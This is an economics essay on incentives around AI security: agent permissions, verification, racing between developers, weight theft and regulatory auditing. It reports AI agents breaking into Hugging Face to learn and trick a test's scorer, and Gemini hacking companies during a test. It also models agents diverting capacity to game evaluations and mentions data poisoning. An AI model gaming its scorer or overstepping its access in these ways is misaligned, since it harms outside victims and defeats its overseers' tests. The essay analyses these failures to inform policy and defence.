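If Crane's account is right, he, like Akerlof's buyers, couldn't see an important fact about the product he was using. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup somewhere else. Railway could have limited what each token allowed, or asked for confirmation before deleting anything, and either change would have protected all its customers. The car-rental firms lost access to their bookings, though they had no say in any of this.

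At Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, attackers took over permissions that belonged to employees and stole $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives the sequence from Binance's own report:

- In June, an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had learned about his role and his colleagues.
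- In September, they put another employee through fake job interviews and sent him a coding assignment that infected his work computer.
- On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' computers. On one of them they found permission to deploy new software.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials and that permission to run the script that began the theft.

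An employer can bear the full cost of a break-in and still depend on people who each have little reason to be careful. Binance said it would absorb the loss itself, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The company had billions of dollars of its own at stake, so harm to outsiders doesn't explain why its defences failed. Its employees had much less to lose. The second engineer was looking for another job, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), and he could never have borne more than a tiny fraction of the loss.

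The AI tool was only one step in the theft, and the prize was so large that the attackers would have had reason to look for another way in. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. But a tool that can help someone on one employee's computer take over two others is much more dangerous than any one of those computers. Whoever decides what such a tool is allowed to access has to consider everyone who might gain control of it.

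### Why firms may skip the checking

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do, but somebody still has to check its work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that checking will become the main limit on what AI can usefully do, because the cost of having an AI perform a task keeps falling while checking the result takes human time and expertise. They point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, were ones people could check in seconds. Agents now take on longer and riskier tasks, which are harder to check.

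A firm that deploys an agent without checking its work keeps the savings, while the risk of hidden errors spreads to others. Competition discourages checking further because a firm that checks everything is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Catalini and his colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check, since fewer junior staff become experts if AI does the work they used to learn from. Using a second AI to check the first may not help much, because it can share the first one's blind spots and give the firm false confidence.

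Their forecast depends on checking continuing to take a lot of time, which will be true of only some tasks. Someone at PocketOS could have refused the deletion in a few seconds if the agent or Railway had asked for confirmation, but judging a month of an agent's accounting would take much longer.

### Can markets discipline an AI agent?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies whether prices can restrain an agent that nobody checks. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, but the views in the paper are his own.

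In his model, each firm hands a fixed amount of computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, which earns the agent a score that the owner doesn't value. A coding agent might, for instance, put its effort into passing evaluation tests without producing software that works. Pinter calls this *diversion*. The agent cares about both the firm's expected profit and the score, and it diverts capacity until one more unit would be worth the same to it in either use:

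- *m* × *R* = *ψ*/(*b0* + *b*)

On the left, *R* is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, and *m* is the share of its profit that the firm can expect to keep. On the right, *b* is the capacity diverted, *ψ* is the weight the agent puts on the score, and *b0* sets how quickly more diversion loses its appeal. (Several of these letters had other meanings in earlier models.)

Prices enter through *R*. When agents everywhere divert more capacity, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, so an agent that diverts even more gives up more profit. With the values in one of Pinter's examples, *R* is 74% higher when agents divert half their capacity than when they divert none. It would still be 59% higher at unchanged wages, because useful capacity is scarcer, so falling wages provide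 only a small part of the restraint.

A shared risk works against this restraint. Diversion can cause a common loss, such as a failure that spreads through systems many firms use. If *X* is total diversion and *ρ* is the fraction of output that survives, the probability *q* of a common loss and the share *m* are

- *q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*)
- *m* = 1 − (1 − *ρ*)*q*

where *ξ* sets how dangerous diversion is. A common loss destroys profit, but Pinter assumes that it leaves the agent's score untouched. If agents expect a lot of diversion, they also expect firms to keep less of their profit, and useful work becomes less attractive compared with the score. Each agent then diverts more.

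In the same example, a common loss destroys 99% of output, and the economy can settle in either of two states. In one, agents divert about 3% of capacity and the probability of a common loss is 14%. In the other, they divert 87% and the probability is 99%. The agents and firms are the same in both states except for their expectations. If there were no common loss, agents would divert about 1.4%.

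Pinter's agent has to aim for profit and have information about how its choices affect profit. That may be a lot to expect of a coding agent that sees only one bug report and some files. If an agent has no information about its owner's wage bill, a fall in wages can't change what it does. Someone would have to build that information into the agent's instructions or training, and much of the discipline would then come from the owner rather than the market.

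### Buying more AI or checking it better

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn its score by cheating. This lowers *ψ*, so the agent diverts less. Verification also benefits other firms by lowering the risk of a common loss, which suggests that firms will buy too little of it.

That isn't always so in the model. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which pushes agents back towards diversion. Each owner ignores this effect and so expects too much from its own verification. Without a common loss, firms would therefore buy slightly too much verification. When there is a common loss, extra verification also makes everyone safer, and this benefit can be larger or smaller than the wage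 effect.

Firms can avoid the wage effect by moving money from capacity to verification. Suppose a firm has 100 units of capacity and its agent diverts 10. The firm cuts its capacity to 97 and spends the savings on verification, which reduces diversion to 7 and so lowers the risk for everyone. The firm still gets 90 units of useful work, so its demand for workers doesn't change, and therefore neither do wages.

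No firm has a reason to shift its budget this way alone, because it has already divided the budget in the way that suits it best, and one firm's shift hardly affects the common risk. Pinter finds that people are better off if all firms make a small shift together, since each firm loses almost nothing and the risk falls.

Catalini, Hui and Wu want much more verification, and Pinter's result is a reason to ask what firms would give up to pay for it. But the wage effect that worries him arises only if many firms act at once. A rule that made only hospitals check their agents more carefully would barely change the wages of programmers or accountants. Verification would then be worth more than his economy-wide calculation suggests, though it would also reduce the common risk less.

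A tax on AI capacity is another way to encourage the shift, and in Pinter's one-industry model firms buy too much capacity. With two industries this may not hold, because more AI in the industry that makes devices can leave software relatively scarce and raise its price, which encourages software agents to do more useful work. In one numerical example, a small tax on capacity makes people better off if it falls on one industry and worse off if it falls on the other. A regulator would need to know a lot about both industries to choose the right one to tax.

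To gauge the sizes involved, Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, for plausible values for an imagined group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly probability of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. None of the twelve sets of answers allows a second, high-diversion state.

These are guesses by AI models about how AI agents misbehave. Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion is largely the models' assumption, and that his own calculation mainly shows how little the common risk adds to it. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the probability of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. Firms that record how their agents use computing time could replace these guesses with measurements.

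## Competition between developers and the cost of a security failure

The firms in Pinter's model would all gain if they all shifted a little money from computing power to checking, but none gains by doing it alone. Developers have a similar problem with speed, because one that spends an extra month testing or securing a model may lose its lead to a rival, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone, in a letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

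### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

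A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the cost balance at

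- *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, a team gains as much as before from cutting safety but is less likely to win and face the added risk, so every team takes less care. A larger *μ* makes the race safer, because ability then matters more and cutting corners gains less.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety most when it is weak. If all teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e* (up to a maximum of 1). If it took more care than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting safety and overtaking it. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

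| Teams | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

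In the model, teams compete in a single race with one winner, choose their level of safety once, and cannot respond to one another. Safety only slows a team down and prevents a disaster. In real markets it can also win customers, and Tsoy finds that competition between deployers generally raises investment in safety.

### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in research on controlling AI, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

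If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and a firm that gets far enough ahead pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, much as in the two-firm game of interdependent security.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 6% if they keep level with the safety threshold. (These numbers are invented, as are those in later worked examples unless a source is named.) If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off if both hold back when that risk exceeds 4% a year. Each might still gain by racing while the other holds back. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so a firm that is behind can't reduce it by slowing down.

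In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when firms know about each other's progress, which is the opposite of the effect in Armstrong's model. A firm that can hide its latest AI model for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong's teams never get a chance to respond, so information only shows them how close the competition is. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond seems closer to the position of AI developers, which release models repeatedly and can change their plans when a rival does.

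High risk may not stop a race if firms can't monitor each other well. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too. When they can't reliably observe whether rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each firm waits for the others to give up.

The firm that is behind may be the most reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who were losing chose unsafe development more often. This matches the behaviour of Armstrong's weak teams, though companies may behave differently from people in a simplified game.

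### How much a common rule could change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far a race between three AI developers could depart from what they themselves would want. The developers compete to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe when they race, compared with 69 months and a 4.1% risk under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

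Developers race partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it adds (an externality) and partly because each wants the prize for coming first. The prize matters more in Gan's main case. At racing speed, another month's delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Without a prize, a developer would accept the delay even if it reduced the hazard by only 0.0075.

But the model assumes the race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the pull of the prize so that developers would put half their computing power into making models more capable. The model shows what could drive such a race, but gives no evidence that one is under way. The common rule is also extreme. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, reaching 69 months would require developers to cut that share from half to less than a thousandth. Halving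 it would add only about four months, because their computing power keeps growing.

A developer that adopts the common pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If every developer had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, with no limit on speed, the risk in the race would still be 54%. An accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

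In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the race between developers. If they published every finding at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. Gan notes that in practice developers publish late, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. His model covers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, so it leaves out what criminals could do with the same findings.

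### Why a developer may guard its models too little

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't cut off the thief's access. The developer loses a competitive advantage, but other people bear the harm if the thief uses the model for attacks.

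Suppose a theft would cost the developer $300 million and everyone else $2.7 billion. Better protection costs $50 million and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $300 million in total but only $30 million to the developer, so the developer doesn't buy the protection. If the likely thief were a competitor and the theft would cost the developer $600 million in lost business, the same protection would be worth $60 million to the developer, and it would buy it. Developers therefore have more reason to protect themselves from commercial rivals than from criminals, who would take no customers.

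Security measures set a developer back more in a race, because locked-down computers slow researchers and a delay can lose the developer its lead. A theft can also make the race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's advantage. In Armstrong's model with full information and *e* = 1, a leader whose advantage falls from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers its safety level by 0.4. Third parties then face risks from both the stolen model and a less careful developer.

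In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights, from one that would stop amateurs to one meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic's account of its security in November 2026 is hard to place on that scale. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began replacing outside software with its own, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

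The number of repairs shows how much work a developer has done, but not which attackers could still get in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the number was typical of what AI now finds across the industry. If so, other developers probably have thousands of similar flaws, and any that haven't looked for them are easier to steal from. At the start of the year, developers faced limited outside pressure to look for such flaws. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary.

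### Who paid for the July break-in

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment on 27 June. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July revealed a more serious problem. OpenAI took the affected software offline, reported a flaw to its maker, JFrog, the next day, and resumed testing on 7 July.

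Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. It investigated further only after another internal alert on 19 July. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI went public a day later.

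OpenAI then asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that 700 of them had taken part in the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. People had thought only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

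The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They had no use for money, and OpenAI was paying for their computing time, so Hugging Face had little chance of deterring them by making the attack unprofitable.

| Who | Part in the break-in | What it had to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Victim | Fix the flaws, rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire investigators and improve its alerts |
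| Hugging Face's users | None | Replace access tokens and check their accounts, as the company advised |
| JFrog | Made software with unknown flaws | Reproduce the flaws and check the fixes |
| OpenAI | Ran the test | Investigate, rebuild research systems, pay outside experts and shut down a research model |

Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, estimates one cost, that of OpenAI's own investigation. By early August the company had used 3 million GPU hours on it (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Three experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, and Forlini thinks about $7 million is a safe guess.

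OpenAI may have taken those hours from its research budget instead of buying more. If so, it still gave up the research those chips could have done. An OpenAI engineer also said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

The users' costs are the easiest to overlook. If 100,000 users each spent ten minutes replacing tokens, and their time was worth $50 an hour, the total would be about $830,000, or about $8 each.

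OpenAI promised to keep its riskiest tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and to surround them with several independent barriers. It also promised to monitor models' written reasoning in all work where the models can use tools. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company is also setting clearer rules about who must respond to an alarm and who can stop a test.

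### Was the cost large enough to change OpenAI's spending?

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had used similar monitoring before, but mostly on models that write OpenAI's code and less on research. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that constantly checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

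OpenAI's products also had protections that the test lacked. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software around its coding product cut models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to leave some protections out of the test, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. But it protected its paying customers better than the strangers its tests might harm, as a firm would if it ignored externalities.

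Suppose monitoring all research would cost $5 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of such a break-in from 50% to 10%. If a break-in costs the developer $7 million, monitoring saves $2.8 million a year on average, so it isn't worth buying. If a break-in costs $15 million, monitoring saves $6 million a year on average, so the developer buys it. Either choice could therefore be justified, depending on how much the investigation alone costs.

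The effect on a company's market value could be far larger. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A 1% fall in that value would be $13 billion, nearly 2,000 times Forlini's $7 million. OpenAI was preparing its own listing when the break-in happened, and Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect the price. Possible legal claims gave OpenAI another reason to take the break-in seriously.

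I would therefore not be surprised if reputation did more than the clean-up bill to change OpenAI's plans.

The company halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A developer hoping to list its shares might do that, but so might one worried only about the model.

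Reputation has two weaknesses as an incentive. It works only if people find out about a security failure, and a developer can often keep one quiet. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Reputation also works best when one company looks worse than the others. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents that summer, so a customer unhappy with OpenAI had few obviously safer alternatives.

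### What Anthropic's delay cost and changed

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. It moved more than 100 additional employees to this work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He argued that six weeks is substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

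Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster, but it is weak evidence that they reward security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a major share index added the company at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, so the main news was not entirely new.

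The same sceptical article notes that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have started. A company that wants credit for caution could announce a delay it needed anyway. However, Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, and a company has legal reasons not to mislead investors there.

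Security may also help a developer hire. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may name such a practice just to fit in. If so, other companies will overestimate how much recruits care.

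Anthropic delayed one training run and its rivals did not have to wait, so the delay probably did little to slow AI as a whole. By Gan's formula, even a developer that stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of an 18-month race would finish only about two weeks late, because it would have more computing power when it resumed.

The six-week delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive just as soon, provided Anthropic uses it to put protections against theft in place before the new model's weights exist. Anthropic can do this without the agreement from rivals that it would need to slow the race. But a thief who wants a model of similar ability can still try to steal one from a less careful developer.

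## What regulators gain and lose by acting

A government could require every developer to protect its models' weights, so that a thief who failed at one company could not succeed at a less careful one. Whether it does depends partly on what its officials stand to gain or lose, because a rule that benefits the public can still hurt their budgets or careers, or expose them to criticism.

### What officials get blamed for

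*Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reviews a book on American agencies edited by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. Wilson was struck more by agencies' "defensive, threat-avoiding, scandal minimizing instincts" than by the hunger for power that critics often blame for the spread of rules. Drug regulators, for example, dread approving a drug that harms people, and worry less about patients who die waiting for one. Agencies dread ridicule almost as much. America's workplace-safety agency got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats and warning farmers about slippery manure than for anything important it did.

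Suppose a new AI model would bring its users benefits worth 30 but has a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,000. (These numbers are invented, as are those in later examples unless a source is named.) The expected damage is 10, so the public is better off with the model. But if officials expect blame for all of the damage and only a tenth of the lost benefits, they weigh expected blame of 10 for allowing the model against 3 for blocking it, and they block it.

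A second model also brings benefits of 30, but it helps scammers take a few dollars each from many people, for total damage of 50, so the public would be better off without it. If officials expect blame for only a twentieth of such scattered damage, they weigh 2.5 against 3 and allow the model. The same officials can therefore be too strict about visible disasters and too lenient about diffuse threats.

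### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why scattered losses produce so little political pressure. Olson's *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry on the theory, starts with an industry of two large firms. If one of them lobbies for a subsidy, it gets half the benefit, and the two can bargain over who pays for the lobbying. Each member of a group of ten gets a tenth of the benefit. In a group of a million, each gets a millionth, and one member's refusal to help makes no difference to the others. Lobbying therefore suffers from the same free riding as security work.

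Suppose a security rule would cost five developers $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. Its total benefits would be twice its costs. But a $5 million lobbying campaign that cuts the chance of the rule by ten percentage points saves each developer an expected $10 million, so a single developer would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Each of the 100 million people has only $10 at stake, which is too little to justify spending even an hour supporting the rule.

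Large groups can organise if they have *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. American farm organisations, for instance, deduct dues from the rebates that cooperatives owe farmers. Victims of AI-written scams have no similar arrangement. The banks that refund them are fewer and have more at stake, so these banks may be the victims' best lobbyists.

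Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. This table uses his category names and adds AI examples.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: developers must compensate companies that their agents break into | Entrepreneurial politics: developers must test whether their models help scammers |
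| **Many pay** | Client politics: taxpayers subsidise a country's AI developers | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund a service that warns everyone about new attacks |

Most rules against diffuse threats belong in the top right cell. The developers know what such a rule would cost them, while most of the people it would protect have never heard of it. "Entrepreneurial" refers to the politician, campaigner or journalist who makes the public care, often with the help of a scandal. Regulation is therefore likely to be sparse for years and then come in a burst after an incident with an obvious culprit. One dramatic break-in is also likely to lead to more rules than a million small frauds that do more damage in total.

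Even a scandal may not be enough to change policy. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, a Niskanen Center interview with the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, reports their finding that scandals can rouse the public enough to overcome big business. But it describes the record of policy change as mixed, especially in the United States.

DeLong relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows beforehand who will bear a rule's costs or get its benefits. This is a serious problem for AI, because a rule that delays a model seems to hurt only one developer until hospitals and security teams find that they were relying on the model too.

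### When an industry wants to be regulated

*The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. By his account, American oil companies wanted import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as good for the industry. He reasoned that refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out. In trucking, which required federal licences, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while freight grew enormously and thousands of firms applied each year.

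A compulsory review of AI models could burden small developers more than large ones. If it costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion a year and 20% for one with $100 million. The larger developer might welcome the review even if it did nothing for security.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway routes were short, and took this as a sign that railways were suppressing a competitor. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report another explanation, that states with long railway routes may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. They also note that governments imposed many environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. In a later version of the theory, by the economist Sam Peltzman, officials seek support from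 every group that cares, so an industry gets only part of what it wants.

A rule can also benefit both an industry and the public. In Laufer and colleagues' game, standards for both the developer and the deployer could raise profits as well as safety. A developer's support for a rule is a reason to check whether the rule shuts out competitors, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

### Why higher fines may not reduce violations

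After a rule passes, somebody has to check that firms obey it. Economists study this with the *inspection game*, in which a firm decides whether to comply and a regulator decides whether to audit, each without seeing the other's choice.

Suppose a firm saves *c* = 2 by skipping required security work and pays a fine of *F* = 40 if the regulator audits it. At an audit rate of 5%, the expected fine is 2, so the firm is indifferent between complying and violating. If the rate were higher, every firm would comply, and the regulator could save money by auditing less. If it were lower, every firm would violate, and the regulator would want to audit more.

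An audit costs the regulator 1, and catching a violation is worth *B* to it. Audits are just worth their cost when the share of firms in violation, multiplied by *B*, equals 1. In equilibrium, therefore,

- audit rate = *c*/*F*
- share of firms in violation = 1/*B*

as long as *F* is greater than *c* and *B* is greater than 1.

| Fine *F* | Value of a catch *B* | Audit rate | Firms in violation |
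|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 80 | 10 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% | 50% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the fine halves the number of audits but does not change the number of violations. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1990, as Franckx (2002) recounts in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*. It contradicted the standard advice, from the economist Gary Becker, to combine very high penalties with few inspections.

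*B* includes whatever officials gain from catching a violator, such as promotion or the satisfaction of doing some good. It is likely to be small for diffuse threats, because no victim will notice that the regulator prevented a $10 loss. Violations should then be common even if the fine is large. Cheaper audits would help more than a larger fine. If an audit cost 0.5 instead of 1, half as many firms would violate, so a rule that makes developers keep their records in a standard form might also do more than raising the fine.

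Raising a fine can still reduce violations if the fine is less than the firm saves by violating, as in the last row of the table. There, the firm violates even though it knows an audit is coming. Raising the fine from 1.5 to 3 would cut violations from 100% to 10%, but raising it from 3 to 40 would cut only audits, from 67% to 5%. Franckx similarly finds that when firms can choose among several levels of compliance, small changes in fines don't affect how often they break the rules, but large ones can.

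The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen objected that real offenders can often choose how far to break a rule, and that higher penalties then do reduce violations. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also challenges the result that higher penalties don't reduce violations, using evolutionary game theory, in which behaviour adapts over time. These objections make the result a poor reason to stop raising fines, though it is still a good reason not to rely on them alone.

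### Announcing the audit rate in advance

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection was that the police can announce a policy and stick to it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses this version, a Stackelberg game in which the inspector moves first. Suppose *B* = 10 is now the harm that the regulator prevents by catching a violation. Without commitment, audits cost 0.05 per firm and uncaught violations do 0.95 of harm per firm, for a total of 1. If the regulator commits to auditing just over 5% of firms, and they believe it, they all comply and the total cost falls to about 0.05.

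Becker's advice now works. With a fine of 80, the regulator can get full compliance from half as many audits.

The promise to audit is hard to keep. If every firm complies, the audits find nothing, and a legislature that sees only clean reports may cut the audit budget. Von Stengel's inspector uses a kind of roulette wheel that others can check. A regulator could similarly choose firms by public lottery, with a minimum number of audits set by law.

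How governments reward inspectors also matters. If inspectors gain only from the violations they catch, they would do best to announce an audit rate just under 5%, so that every firm violates and every audit finds a violation. This is much worse for the public than when the regulator makes no commitment and 10% of firms violate.

Firms can also exploit the timing of audits, because they can see when one has happened. Suppose the regulator can audit a developer once a year and is equally likely to choose any quarter. The developer complies until the audit and then skips the security work for the rest of the year, an average of four and a half months. With the same costs and fine as before, von Stengel's formulas give a much better plan. The regulator audits in the first quarter with probability 1/23. If it hasn't used the audit yet, it does so in the second quarter with probability 1/22 and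 in the third with probability 1/21, and otherwise waits for the fourth. The average time without security work falls to about 24 days.

Such small probabilities are enough because the fine is 20 times what the developer saves. With a single test before release, by contrast, the developer can relax after passing it.

### Where to send a limited number of auditors

Regulators also have to decide what to audit. Suppose a reviewer can check either a model's coding or its medical advice, and an attacker can do harm worth 2 through unchecked coding or 8 through unchecked medical advice. If the reviewer always checks medicine, the attacker does harm of 2 through coding. If the reviewer picks by coin toss, the attacker chooses medicine and does expected harm of 4. The best plan is to check medicine at random 80% of the time, which limits the expected harm to 1.6 whichever the attacker chooses.

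Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using Stackelberg security games for AI oversight. In these games, the defender commits to a random pattern of protection, and the attacker learns the odds before choosing a target. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals and Los Angeles airport have used such games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues put the savings to the US government at more than $100 million.

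They suggest three uses. Auditors could decide which training data to recheck, since about 250 corrupted examples can be enough to plant a hidden fault in a model. Evaluators could decide how to divide their time among subjects such as law, medicine and coding. A company with several models could decide which to trust with which tasks.

Kim and colleagues report no experiments and leave building test systems to future work. An airport has a fixed number of terminals, and its managers have some idea how much harm an attack on each would do. People can use an AI model for almost anything, new uses appear constantly, and nobody knows the harm from each well enough to estimate the payoffs the paper's method needs. The defenders in the paper are mostly auditors, evaluators and deployers. A government agency could use the same method, but only if its officials want to reduce total harm and not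 just the harm they would be blamed for.

### The June action against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump told American agencies to set up a framework for developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

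An Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive told officials about it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The government disclosed no specific threat.

Wilson's remarks about avoiding scandals fit this case better than his table does. Once officials knew about the flaw, people could have blamed them for any attack that used it. Officials would have taken less blame for work that Anthropic's customers couldn't do. The table fits poorly because officials acted before any publicly known disaster and imposed a heavy cost on one of the largest companies in a concentrated industry.

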